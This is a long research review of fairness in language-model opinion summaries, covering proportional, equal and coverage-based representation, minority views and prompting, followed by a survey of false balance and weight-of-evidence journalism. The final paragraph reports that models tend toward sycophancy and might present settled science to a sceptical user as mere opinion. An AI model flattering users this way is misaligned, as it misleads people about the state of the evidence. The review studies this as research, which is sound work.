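Language models write their own sentences, so nobody can simply count the posts they select. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, solved this by having ChatGPT split each summary into statements with one opinion apiece and using a classifier to label each statement left or right. If T_L and T_R are the two sides' shares of the input, and S_L and S_R their shares of the summary, the bias is

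(T_L − T_R)/2 − (S_L − S_R)/2

With only two sides, this simplifies to T_L − S_L, the left's share of the input minus its share of the summary. Huang and colleagues say that an even summary of a 70–30 input is unfair, and it scores 0.2. By the same formula, a five–five summary of the city's comments would score 0.3. Huang and colleagues also gave half weight to any statement containing the words "the minority", a crude way to recognise that a sentence can state how common a view is as well as take up space.

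Li, Zhang and colleagues (December 2024) objected in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that proportional representation favors repeated points. In their example, 67% of a hotel's reviews are positive and mostly mention the same two things, while the 33% that are negative divide evenly among four complaints. A proportional summary has to repeat one of the positive points and leave out complaints to make room.

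The alternative is the original form of equal coverage, which uses documents rather than a list of distinct arguments. A separate model estimates the probability that each document supports each sentence of the summary. A side's coverage is the average of these probabilities over its documents and all the sentences, and overall coverage is the same average over everyone's documents. The unfairness score is the average distance between each side's coverage and the overall coverage, so 0 is best.

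Suppose a summary of the city's comments has three sentences. One gives an argument that appears in all 600 copies of the letter and in no other comment. The other two give arguments for the charge, made by 100 and 50 of the 200 supporters. Coverage is then (600/800)/3 = 0.25 for opponents and (100/200 + 50/200)/3 = 0.25 for supporters, so the summary gets a perfect score for equal coverage. One sentence is enough for the opponents because so many of them sent the same text. If we count distinct arguments instead, the summary covers a quarter of one side's arguments and a third of the other's, so the two ways of measuring equal coverage can give slightly different results.

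Li and colleagues compared their measure, equal coverage, with people's judgements in 25 cases where it disagreed with proportional representation. Each case had eight product reviews and a summary by GPT-3.5. The raters agreed with equal coverage in 17 cases and proportional representation in the other eight. This is modest support for equal coverage, partly because the raters had to list every unique opinion before judging the summary, which may have encouraged them to think of fairness as coverage.

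Voting theory offers other rules for choosing which opinions get a place. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses one called *balanced justified representation*, which requires every selected opinion to represent about the same number of people. With ten places and 1,000 commenters, each place would represent about 100 people, so the campaign letter could fill six. The paper acknowledges that such a selection can contain redundant opinions.

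### Do models leave out minority views?

The largest test so far is DeliberationBank, which *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* introduced in October 2025. Its researchers asked 300 Americans for a written opinion on each of ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance, and collected 3,000 opinions. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one question and rated a summary on how well it reflected their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

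The researchers also had general-purpose models rate the same summaries, but the correlation between the models' ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4. So the researchers trained a small model on the human ratings, which reached a correlation of about 0.48, and used it to score summaries by 18 models. Average scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 out of 1. Scores rose as the input grew from 10 opinions to about 100, but improved little between 100 and 300.

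To test minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways:

- By self-report, a person was in the minority if they answered yes when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States.
- By wording, an opinion was in the minority if software that compares the meanings of texts found it unusual. For tariffs, the researchers took the most unusual tenth of the opinions within each stance.

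Self-reported minority opinions and unusual opinions both generally received lower scores for how well the summary reflected them. For self-reported minorities, the gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For unusual opinions, it averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Across all ten original questions, the gap for unusual opinions was about 0.036, compared with 0.001 for randomly picked groups of the same size. Every model showed this gap.

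The effect is therefore consistent but small. One point on the raters' five-point scale corresponds to 0.125, so a gap of 0.036 is less than a third of a point. The gap may also be inaccurate, because the trained judge's scores match people's only moderately and the judge itself could score unusual text lower.

Neither definition of a minority means the less popular side of a dispute. The self-reported group included people who were unsure, and the unusual opinions included one from someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. The two groups barely overlapped. A good summary of 1,000 opinions can arguably leave out the kombucha opinion, and even a perfectly proportional summary would reflect a rare opinion less well than a common one. So the study shows that models favour typical opinions, but not that they give the smaller side of a dispute less than its share.

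Li and colleagues come closer to answering that question because they sorted documents by stance or political leaning. They tested 13 models and found that the direction of the bias depended on the kind of text. The models overrepresented supporters of a proposition in summaries of tweets and opponents in summaries of news articles. All of them favoured left-leaning tweets, while most favoured right-leaning news. In product reviews they tended to overrepresent negative opinions, but when the researchers grouped the inputs by which opinion was in the majority, nearly all the models favoured the majority opinion. A developer who corrected for a general left or right bias would therefore make some summaries worse. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

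### Political news and the size of the model

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested whether larger models summarise political news more fairly. They had 13 open-weight models summarise 742 articles about 181 events, with each event covered by at least one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning publisher.

They measured equal representation by labelling each sentence of a summary left, centre or right and subtracting the smallest share from the largest. For proportional representation, which they call ratio fairness, they measured the distance between the mix of political leanings in the articles and the mix a classifier assigned to the whole summary. Lower scores are fairer on both measures. The table gives three sizes from each family of models, including the largest, in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

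| Model | Gap between largest and smallest share | Distance from the input's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.586 | 0.409 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.481 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.578 | 0.517 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.569 | 0.509 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.590 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.613 | 0.420 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.553 | 0.470 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.578 | 0.412 |
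| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 0.496 | 0.589 |

In all three model families, the size that scores best for equal representation scores worst for proportional representation. Huang and colleagues conclude that medium-sized models offer the best compromise across five measures, including how neutral the tone is and how many of the people and organisations in the articles appear in the summary. On equal representation alone, the best size is medium for Gemma, the smallest for Llama and the largest for Qwen. These results suggest that a larger model doesn't reliably produce a fairer summary, and that which size is fairest depends on the definition of fairness.

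Some of the conflict between the two scores, which the paper describes as a fundamental trade-off, probably comes from how they are measured. For 75 of the 181 events, the source material was exactly three articles, one from each leaning, so equal and proportional representation required the same summary. The two scores could still diverge because one counts sentences and the other uses the classifier's confidence about the whole text. A classifier can be 90% confident that a summary is left-leaning without 90% of the summary's content coming from the left.

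Balanced input didn't produce balanced summaries either. When each leaning supplied the same number of articles, the centre's share of the summary was between 4% and 22%, instead of a third. The smallest Qwen model's summaries were 54% left-leaning and the largest Gemma model's were 66% right-leaning. These figures depend on labels that describe publishers, not individual articles, but they suggest that a model given an even selection of sources won't necessarily divide its summary evenly.

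### Does the order of the comments matter?

In recent tests, it has made little difference which side's text a model reads first, though a city summarising comments might worry about this because earlier research found that summarising software relied too heavily on whatever came first. Huang and colleagues put a left-leaning, a centrist or a right-leaning article first and compared the results with a random order. None of their 195 tests found a significant difference. About ten should have done so by chance alone, which suggests that the tests weren't very sensitive, but the measured effects were also tiny.

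DeliberationBank tested for a similar effect in much longer inputs. Two models summarized lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, and the study checked whether the summaries reflected comments near the start better than later ones. The scores rose and fell along the list with no consistent trend, although the study mentions "order bias" among its contributions and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites it as evidence that summaries are sensitive to the order of the input.

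Order can still matter when the input is too long, because a system may cut off the end. In their 2024 experiments, Huang and colleagues sorted tweets by time and kept only the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the most their models could read. Current models accept far more text, but a consultation with 50,000 responses may exceed even their limits. If the campaign letters arrived in the first week, a system that cut off the later comments would summarise mainly the campaign.

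### Telling the model how many people hold each view

A user who wants a proportional summary could ask the model to count first. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, tested a prompt that told the model to count the texts on each side and then write a "balanced summary" that accurately reflected those numbers. They tried it on sets of eight product reviews or 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and in the rest one side had three quarters of the texts.

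The table shows how far the mix of views in the summaries was from the mix in the input, using the formula from the 2024 study. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and a negative change means that counting helped.

| Model | Reviews, plain prompt | Change with counting | Tweets, plain prompt | Change with counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30.8 | −3.5 | 32.6 | −2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 28.4 | +1.0 | 34.3 | −0.7 |
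| Llama 3, 8 billion | 28.0 | +5.9 | 34.6 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 26.9 | +0.5 | 38.4 | −3.1 |

Asking for a count helped in only half of these cases, and never by much. It helped more consistently when the prompt also included an instruction to be fair or to think step by step. The small Llama model did worse, and in one example it skipped the count and just wrote the summary.

Another measure was the percentage of summaries that underrepresented one side. For political tweets, it stayed between 64% and 67% for every model and prompt, and was often exactly 66.7%. Two thirds of the inputs were skewed, so this is the figure we would expect if every summary split its space about evenly regardless of the input. Either the models did split the space this way, or the measure was too coarse to detect anything else. The prompt may have contributed to the problem, since "balanced" can easily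 mean "equal".

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues wrote the actual count into the prompt, and the summaries matched the input more closely than those from any other prompt. Someone has to obtain that count first, but a system that classifies and tallies every comment already has it.

Instructions about fairness can also have side effects. In the political news study, asking for fairness caused models in all three families to mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, tested prompts based on the mix of views in the input with three small models. Equal coverage improved overall, but a model that judged the summaries usually preferred those written with ordinary prompts. The loss of quality was severe for Gemma 2 and slight for Mistral.

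Li and colleagues got better results from further training. For each set of documents, they had the model write one ordinary summary and two more after removing some documents from the side it had favoured or neglected. They then trained it to produce summaries more like the fairest of the three. All three models they tested covered the opposing sides more equally afterwards, with no loss of summary quality.

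A system can also set the balance between views before the model writes anything. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that models dwell less on the majority when they receive a small selection of opinions that preserves the mix of the whole. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues extracted each film critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing, calculated the set of verdicts that disagreed least with the critics overall, and asked the model only to put the result into words. This method gave consistent results across models. Without it, some strong models, such as GPT-5, still handled the disagreement well, but many weaker ones did not.

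However, steady results can still be unfair. If the calculation adds up the disagreements and picks the verdict with the smallest total, it will choose the majority's view on each aspect. If seven of ten critics liked the plot, the system would record that the plot is good, and the view of the three who disliked it would be lost before the model started writing.

### For and against proportional summaries

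The best argument for proportional representation is that it stops a summary from misleading readers with true statements. In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) imagine a hotel where 60% of reviewers are satisfied and 40% complain about noise. Retrieval picks the reviews most similar to the user's question, which tend to come from the larger group. Every claim in the answer may come from a real review, yet the user never learns that 40% of reviewers complained about noise.

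One remedy is to choose reviews so that their mix of opinions, from strongly negative to strongly positive, matches that of the whole collection. For hotel reviews, this reduced the mismatch by 80%. A panel of five models preferred the resulting answers to ordinary ones for 51 of 156 questions and preferred the ordinary ones for 8. The other 97 were ties, so a large improvement in the selection often made no visible difference to the answer.

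The panel's verdict also depended on the criterion. When it judged how accurately an answer showed how common each view was, the proportional method came out 8 percentage points ahead of one that only selected varied opinions. When it judged only whether every viewpoint appeared, the two methods were about equal. Proportional selection is therefore more useful to a reader who wants to know how many guests complained than to one who only wants to know what the complaints were.

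Another advantage of a proportional summary is that it requires no opinion about which views deserve attention. An official can justify the division of space by pointing to the number of comments on each side, whereas giving 200 supporters as much space as 800 opponents would need a separate justification.

The usual objection to proportional summaries is that the comments may be a skewed sample, in which case the summary reproduces the skew. Thakur and colleagues accept this and describe their target as an input to the method, not a claim about the wider population. Defenders can reply that the fault lies in the sample, which analysts should correct, or at least describe, before anyone divides up the space. That seems right, but it helps only those who know how the sample is skewed. A city that doesn't know can claim that an eight-to-two split of sentences matches the comments it received,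 but not that the split is neutral.

The problem is harder when a rare argument matters more than all the common ones. Suppose one of the four arguments against the charge appears in only one of 1,000 comments: the only road to the city's hospital lies inside the zone, and the plan has no exemption for patients. If a 200-word summary divided its space by the number of comments, this argument would get a fifth of a word. In practice it would be left out, even though it might lead the city to change the plan.

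The other two rules don't solve this problem. Equal representation would cut the opponents' space from 160 words to 100, leaving even less room for the hospital argument. Equal coverage does better, because it counts that argument as one in four instead of one comment in 1,000. But a summary that included a random half of each side's arguments would still omit it half the time. No rule about shares can identify an important argument, because importance depends on what the argument shows. Someone has to read the rare comments and judge them. American agencies already have to do this, because they must respond to significant comments.

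Much of the conflict between the rules disappears if the summary states how many people hold each view. Li and colleagues point out that language models can write "most" or "a few", so the number of sentences no longer has to show how common a view is. The city's summary could begin, "Of 1,000 comments, 800 opposed the charge, including 600 copies of one letter." That sentence reports the proportions more precisely than dividing ten sentences eight to two could, and it leaves nine sentences for the arguments, including the one about the hospital.

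Some readers may still take the amount of space a view gets as a sign of its popularity or strength. Repetition swayed the people in Yousif and colleagues' experiments even when they had noticed it, so a number in the opening sentence may not fully counteract nine sentences that treat the sides alike. Putting the number next to each argument ("one commenter pointed out", "about 600 people, using the same letter, objected") would probably help. But when the evidence strongly favours one side, equal space can mislead readers even if every number is correct.

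## False balance and weight-of-evidence reporting

False balance means giving opposing sides equal space when the evidence strongly favours one of them. Newspapers and broadcasters did this long before language models began summarising disputes. Researchers have measured how often journalists do it and tested in experiments what readers conclude from it.

### Where the balance rule came from

The political scientist Robert Entman, quoted in *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), defines balance as presenting "legitimate spokespersons" of the conflicting sides in any "significant dispute" and giving both sides "roughly equal attention". This is close to the rule of equal representation from the last section, but it requires reporters to judge which spokespersons are legitimate and which disputes are significant.

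Balanced reporting frees journalists from having to judge who is right. In *Weight-of-Evidence Reporting* (Nieman Reports, 2005), the journalism scholar Sharon Dunwoody explains that most journalists have neither the time nor the training to check scientific claims. A science reporter may cover nanotechnology one week and stem cells the next. She describes two norms that developed as substitutes for checking. Objectivity requires the reporter to reproduce a source's claim accurately, whether or not the claim is true. Balance requires the reporter to include all the competing claims, so that the truth is somewhere in the story. Readers also expect journalists to pass on information, and Dunwoody thinks they react badly when a reporter declares one position truer than another. From 1949 to 1987, the Federal Communications Commission's fairness doctrine also required American broadcasters to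 cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views.

Dunwoody respects these norms but thinks they mislead people. When researchers gave readers balanced stories, the readers concluded that nobody knows what is true, not that the truth was somewhere in the story. A chatbot that lists points for and against without comment risks giving its users the same impression.

The journalist Ross Gelbspan, whom Boykoff and Boykoff also quote, regards presenting the best arguments of both sides with equal weight as a fundamental check on bias when the issue is political or social. He objects only when reporters treat competing views on a scientific question as if they had equal scientific support.

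### Fifteen years of climate coverage

Boykoff and Boykoff tried to measure this problem in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal. They found 3,543 news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002, sampled 636, and coded each relevant story on two questions.

Of the 340 stories that dealt with whether humans contribute to global warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that they do and the view that natural fluctuations explain the warming. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, an approach the researchers considered closest to the science. About 6% presented only the human contribution, and another 6% emphasised doubts about it.

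The second question was what to do. Of 367 stories, 78% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious and voluntary measures to urgent and mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, a decision that drew a serious objection (discussed below).

In 1988 and 1989, most stories emphasised the human contribution to global warming, but from 1990 balanced accounts became the most common. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute this to the growing politicisation of the issue and to a small group of sceptics who became regular sources. Around the same time, government officials replaced scientists as the sources reporters cited most.

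The study compares every year's coverage with the same scientific position, which I think exaggerates the fault in the early coverage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, said in its first report, in 1990, that the warming observed so far could be largely natural. It did not report a "discernible" human influence until its second report, in the mid-1990s. A balanced story about the cause of past warming was therefore much more defensible in 1991 than in 2001.

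The figures are also old. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (2021), McAllister, Daly and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, repeated the exercise with nearly 5,000 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in newspapers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Nine out of ten accurately reported the science on the human contribution to climate change, according to Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate*. McAllister notes that people still cite the 2004 paper as evidence of persistent bias, although its data end in 2002. A language model trained on those citations may repeat the mistake.

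### Weight of evidence, or weight of experts?

Dunwoody's remedy is *weight-of-evidence reporting*. Reporters still quote their sources accurately and mention more than one point of view, but they also find out "where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies" and tell the audience, without having to determine the truth themselves.

Her example is an October 2005 story in the journal *Science* about the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Some scientists feared that global warming could shut these currents down and drastically chill Europe. The reporter, Richard Kerr, presented that view and the opposing one, and made clear that most experts at a recent meeting expected a slowdown at worst.

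Weight-of-evidence reporting sounds like an assessment of arguments, but Kerr's readers learned about the balance between the views from a headcount. Dunwoody's own description begins with evidence and expert thought and ends with the point of view that has won over "the majority of experts". Using a headcount is understandable, since a reporter who can't judge the evidence can still ask ten specialists what they think. However, it means that weight-of-evidence reporting often has the weaknesses of a headcount. If the specialists all rely on one model, for example, the majority is weaker evidence than it looks.

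Weighing the evidence is much more demanding than reporting what most scientists believe. Douglas (2012), in *Weighing Complex Evidence in a Democratic Society*, lists three requirements for a method: it must handle many kinds of evidence, combine them rigorously, and be open to examination and criticism by other experts. A sentence about what most scientists believe meets none of these requirements on its own, though it may summarise work that does.

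In the invented city, a story of the first kind would report that ten of twelve transport economists expect the congestion charge to reduce traffic. A story of the second kind would report how much car counts fell after other cities introduced similar charges, and whether those cities resemble this one. A reporter can write the first in an afternoon, but the second gives readers evidence they can examine, which would still be useful if the economists changed their minds.

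### Rules at the BBC and Wikipedia

The BBC's editorial guidelines require "due impartiality", where "due" means adequate and appropriate to the subject, the type of programme and what the audience expects. Under the related principle of "due weight", views needn't get equal time, and a minority view needn't get the same weight as a prevailing consensus. A 2011 review suggested that some of the BBC's science coverage had been falsely balanced, and the BBC began running workshops on the problem. In 2014 the BBC Trust, then its governing body, stressed the importance of trying to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and making that clear to audiences. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, quotes this alongside the ethics handbook of the American broadcaster NPR, which tells journalists to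 acknowledge when "the balance of evidence" weighs heavily on one side.

The Trust's rule is about agreement among scientists and NPR's is about evidence, though Koehler treats them as similar and they would usually produce the same story. The stories would differ when most specialists hold a view for which the published evidence is thin, or when a strong new result has not yet persuaded many people. In the second case, a journalist following the Trust's wording would report the old majority view, while one following NPR's would have to decide how good the new result is.

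Under Wikipedia's more mechanical rule, an article should represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. The number of editors or members of the public who hold a view is irrelevant. A view held by a tiny minority may get no space in a general article, which is why the article on the Earth doesn't weigh up the claim that it is flat. Wikipedia uses the term "undue weight" for giving such a view more space than its sources justify.

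Another Wikipedia policy bars editors from adding their own analysis, so they can't settle a dispute by working out who has the better argument. They may assess whether a source is reliable, but must then report what the reliable sources contain. This suits a project with many anonymous contributors, because two editors who disagree about nuclear power can still agree on what the main textbooks contain. The drawback is that an article can't reach a conclusion before its sources do. It will also overstate the support for a view that ten reliable sources took from one place, unless an editor notices.

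All these rules require a judgement about whose agreement counts. If a chatbot applied Wikipedia's due-weight rule to its search results without first deciding which sources were reliable, it would give the most weight to the views of whoever published the most.

### A full count and two comments

Koehler tested whether readers correct for false balance when a headcount accompanies two opposing quotations. In his second study, 393 Americans each read one statement about economics and a table of real percentages showing how a panel of prominent economists had responded to it.

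| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

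In the control half of the design, people saw only the table. In the other half, they also read one short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed, labelled as such. Everyone then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the probability that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 similar economists would agree with the statement.

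The table contained everything needed to answer these questions, so the comments should have made no difference. For the carbon tax, for instance, the chance that two randomly chosen panellists share an opinion is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. Yet people who had read the comments distinguished less sharply between the first two statements and the last two, almost entirely because they perceived less agreement on the first two than the control group did. The order of the table and the comments didn't matter.

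The effect was modest, and on the question about 20 more economists it wasn't statistically significant by itself. Koehler's three earlier experiments, which used film reviews, found an effect in the same direction. People saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews and estimated its overall score out of 100. In the first experiment, those who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews rated good films 34 points above mediocre ones, compared with 35 points for those who saw only the counts. When participants had to rate each excerpt first, which forced them to read it, the figures were 31 and 35. Koehler suspects that the effect would be larger in ordinary news, where a quotation gets more attention than a background sentence about what most experts think.

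He also asked whether there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the two high-consensus statements, people who had read both comments were less likely to think so. I'm less sure that this was an error. The economist who disagreed about taxi prices wrote that the policy was probably good but that "some people will lose". A reader could infer that the panel had agreed about the overall benefit, but not about whether the losses were acceptable. That is a good reason to be less confident that the experts have settled the policy, though it doesn't justify misjudging how many of them agreed.

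A headcount can still be useful. *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty* (Kohl et al., 2016), which Dunwoody co-wrote, tested her proposal and found that telling readers how experts were divided could remove some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. In three experiments on climate change, *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) similarly found that contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement and that a corrective statement about the consensus reduced this effect. These findings are compatible with Koehler's. A count helps readers who would otherwise see only two opposing voices, but it doesn't entirely cancel the effect of those voices.

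This supports the last section's doubt about summaries that state the numbers once and then treat both sides equally. If ten of twelve economists expect less traffic and the summary quotes one from each side, some readers will think economists are more divided than they are.

### Adding scientists to the panel

Broadcasters can also invite guests in proportion to the evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 887 participants, nearly all German students. Participants read about an invented disease and a recommended vaccine against it, then watched a mock television discussion in which someone attacked the vaccine's safety and the health authorities' honesty. Some saw three defenders of the vaccine and three opponents, while others saw five defenders and one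 opponent.

The discussion made people less favourable to vaccination, and adding more defenders didn't reduce this effect. In the first two experiments, only one person per side spoke, while the other guests appeared on screen in silence. In the third, everybody spoke, but the researchers divided the same arguments among the speakers. Outnumbering the opponents still had no detectable effect.

Having a defender answer the opponent's claims did help, compared with having all the defenders stay silent. Giving some participants a short explanation of false balance beforehand, as the second and third experiments did, also helped. The table shows how much of the variation in people's changes of view each measure explained in the third experiment, excluding variation explained by the other measures.

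| | An answer to the claims | A warning about false balance | Five defenders to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to vaccination | 11.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Intention to get vaccinated | 12.9% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Confidence in the vaccine | 15.4% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The warning had statistically significant effects on intention and confidence, and in the second experiment it helped on all three measures. It is easy to use, since a broadcaster can put the same text before any discussion. But Schmid and colleagues tested it only on discussions where one side was wrong. The text didn't state whether the coming discussion was falsely balanced, so it might also lead viewers to dismiss a minority that has a good case. That seems worth testing before anyone puts such a notice above every AI summary.

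Answering the claims had a far larger effect than either, and adding more supporters didn't work in this setting. Viewers may have been right to ignore the supporters. A producer chooses the guests, so five defenders in a studio reveal little about how doctors in general are divided, and nobody told the viewers that the ratio represented anything. Stating how many experts held each view, with a source, might have worked better.

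### From agreement about facts to support for policy

Many researchers who want the public to know about scientific consensus hope that this knowledge will also change people's attitudes. In the *gateway belief model*, learning that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming would raise someone's estimate of scientific agreement. The higher estimate would make them more convinced that climate change is happening and more worried about it, and these changes would increase their support for public action.

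The model's first step is well established, but the later ones are disputed. Supporters can point to *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans. In that study, raising people's estimates of scientific agreement changed their beliefs and worry, and those changes were associated with changes in support for action.

Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested the message in a more realistic setting. They added two sentences about the scientific consensus near the end of a news story about climate change raising the price of beer. Among 1,048 Americans, those sentences raised estimates of scientific agreement about as much as stating the 97% figure alone. Neither version changed other attitudes to climate change. In a pilot study with 472 people, readers of articles that mentioned the consensus believed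 more firmly in climate change than people who read no article, but support for action didn't differ significantly.

Rode and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and note that the results seem to depend on the method. Studies that question the same people before and after the message tend to support the model, while comparisons of separate groups often find no effect on policy views. Asking people twice makes small changes easier to detect, but it may also let them guess what the researcher hopes to find. Critics have also questioned the statistics. Some studies find an indirect effect without a total one, meaning that people whose estimates of consensus rose also became more supportive, but the group that saw the message was no more supportive overall than the group that didn't.

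Rode later led a meta-analysis that supports the model. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combines nine studies with 12,975 participants and reports significant effects on every step, including support for public action. In *What is the Impact of Consensus Messages in Germany?*, Tschötschel calls the increase in support slight and notes that seven of the nine studies were American. In Germany, where he ran one of the experiments, the effects were almost negligible, probably because most Germans already accept the science and support for climate policy is already high.

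A consensus message reliably changes what people think scientists believe, and in some places it also changes their policy views a little. Giving people a relevant fact may change policy views more, judging by Yang's experiment with driving times in New York. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the topics differ and people probably have firmer opinions about climate policy than about a new toll. Tschötschel also describes an experiment by Göbel and colleagues (2026) in which 943 Germans watched an educational video. Those who had first seen the 97% figure learned more from the video, which suggests that a headcount can be a useful introduction to the evidence as well as a substitute for it.

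A larger effect on policy views wouldn't necessarily be better, because the summary might have misled some of the people it persuaded. A resident might support the congestion charge because she has learned that traffic will probably fall, which is a proper use of the forecast, or because she took "ten of twelve economists agree" to mean that they recommend the charge. An experiment that measured only her support would count both cases as successes.

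### Who decides that a dispute is one-sided?

The charge of false balance became common in political journalism during the 2016 American presidential election, when critics accused newspapers of treating Hillary Clinton's faults as equal to Donald Trump's. Liz Spayd, then the public editor of the New York Times, replied in *The Truth About 'False Balance'* (2016). She thought many critics really wanted journalists to apply their own moral and ideological judgements to the candidates. She asked whether reporters who decided that Clinton's private email server was a minor matter would then have to stop covering it to avoid confusing the public.

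I think Spayd was right that people had begun applying the charge of false balance to questions it doesn't suit. No body of research establishes how much an email server matters compared with something Trump said. But equal coverage doesn't avoid the judgement she objected to, because an editor who gives two scandals the same space is also judging their relative importance. The defensible version of the charge is narrower and resembles Gelbspan's: it applies where a claim is factual and the evidence is lopsided, and a reporter who makes the charge should be able to point to that evidence.

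An older complaint is that the charge of false balance is an excuse for silencing people. *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's response to the 2004 study, accused Boykoff and Boykoff of making a case for censorship. The institute, a free-market advocacy group, had a stake in the dispute, since Boykoff and Boykoff name it among the lobby groups that had influenced American climate policy. The accusation also doesn't fit the study well, because the kind of story they considered closest to the science presented both sides and made clear which had more support.

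Reporters might also declare a debate closed too early, which is more worrying. Dunwoody grants that what is true "might change as time goes on", and her own example of the Atlantic currents illustrates this. In 2024, 44 climate scientists warned the Nordic Council of Ministers in an open letter that the risk of these currents collapsing had been greatly underestimated. Someone who read in 2005 that the experts expected only a slowdown, and considered the question settled, would have been overconfident, even though an open letter doesn't show that most specialists have changed their minds.

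Weight-of-evidence reporting can handle this if it is done as Dunwoody describes. The story includes the minority view, so readers know it exists, and gives a date for the majority view. AI systems need the date even more than newspapers do, since a model may have learned about an expert majority from articles that are several years old. "In a 2005 meeting, most of the experts expected a slowdown" remains true whatever happens later, unlike "experts expect a slowdown".

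The remaining objection concerns the step from facts to policy, where the 2004 study itself went wrong. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) points out that Boykoff and Boykoff included in one consensus both the claim that humans contribute to warming and the claim that governments must take immediate and mandatory action, so they could count balanced coverage of policy options as bias. Four years later, Maxwell Boykoff criticised a debate moderator for the same mistake. She had asked the candidates how many believed that climate change was "a serious threat and caused by human activity". He replied that the cause was a matter of clear scientific consensus, but the seriousness of the threat was "a judgment call, worth legitimate debate and discussion".

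The 2004 paper did include evidence of agreement on action. A 1990 declaration, issued after a meeting of more than 700 scientists, urged countries to act immediately, so a headcount of scientists on that question might well have been lopsided. But whether to act at once depends on the costs, who bears them and how much people today owe to future generations, and climate scientists have no special authority on most of that. A newspaper could report the declaration prominently and still give equal space to the arguments for and against mandatory limits.

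Separating the two kinds of claim answers much of this objection. A story on the invented city's charge should report the weight of evidence on the traffic forecast and give balanced treatment to the question of whether drivers or bus passengers ought to pay. The separation takes work because people seldom state facts and values in separate sentences. It would also lower the 2004 study's headline figures, since the 78% would no longer count as bias and only the 53% would remain.

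### False balance in chatbots

Researchers have only begun to measure false balance in chatbots. A study published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 included it in a test of medical answers. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions each to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated about half of the 250 answers problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They rated 30% somewhat problematic and about 20% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on nutrition.

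According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the raters paid particular attention to false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. But this was one of several criteria, and neither account gives a separate figure for it, so the 50% is not a rate of false balance. The researchers also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and the models are nearly two years old. The kind of question made a large difference. Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. Asking for a list may lead a model to include weak items alongside strong ones, though the study wasn't designed to show that.

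False balance could also appear when a user expresses doubt. Models tend to tell people what they want to hear (sycophancy), so a model might present settled science to a climate sceptic as one opinion among several. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 responses from three small open-weight models to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The same questions came with a neutral remark, an expression of concern, mild scepticism or strong scepticism.
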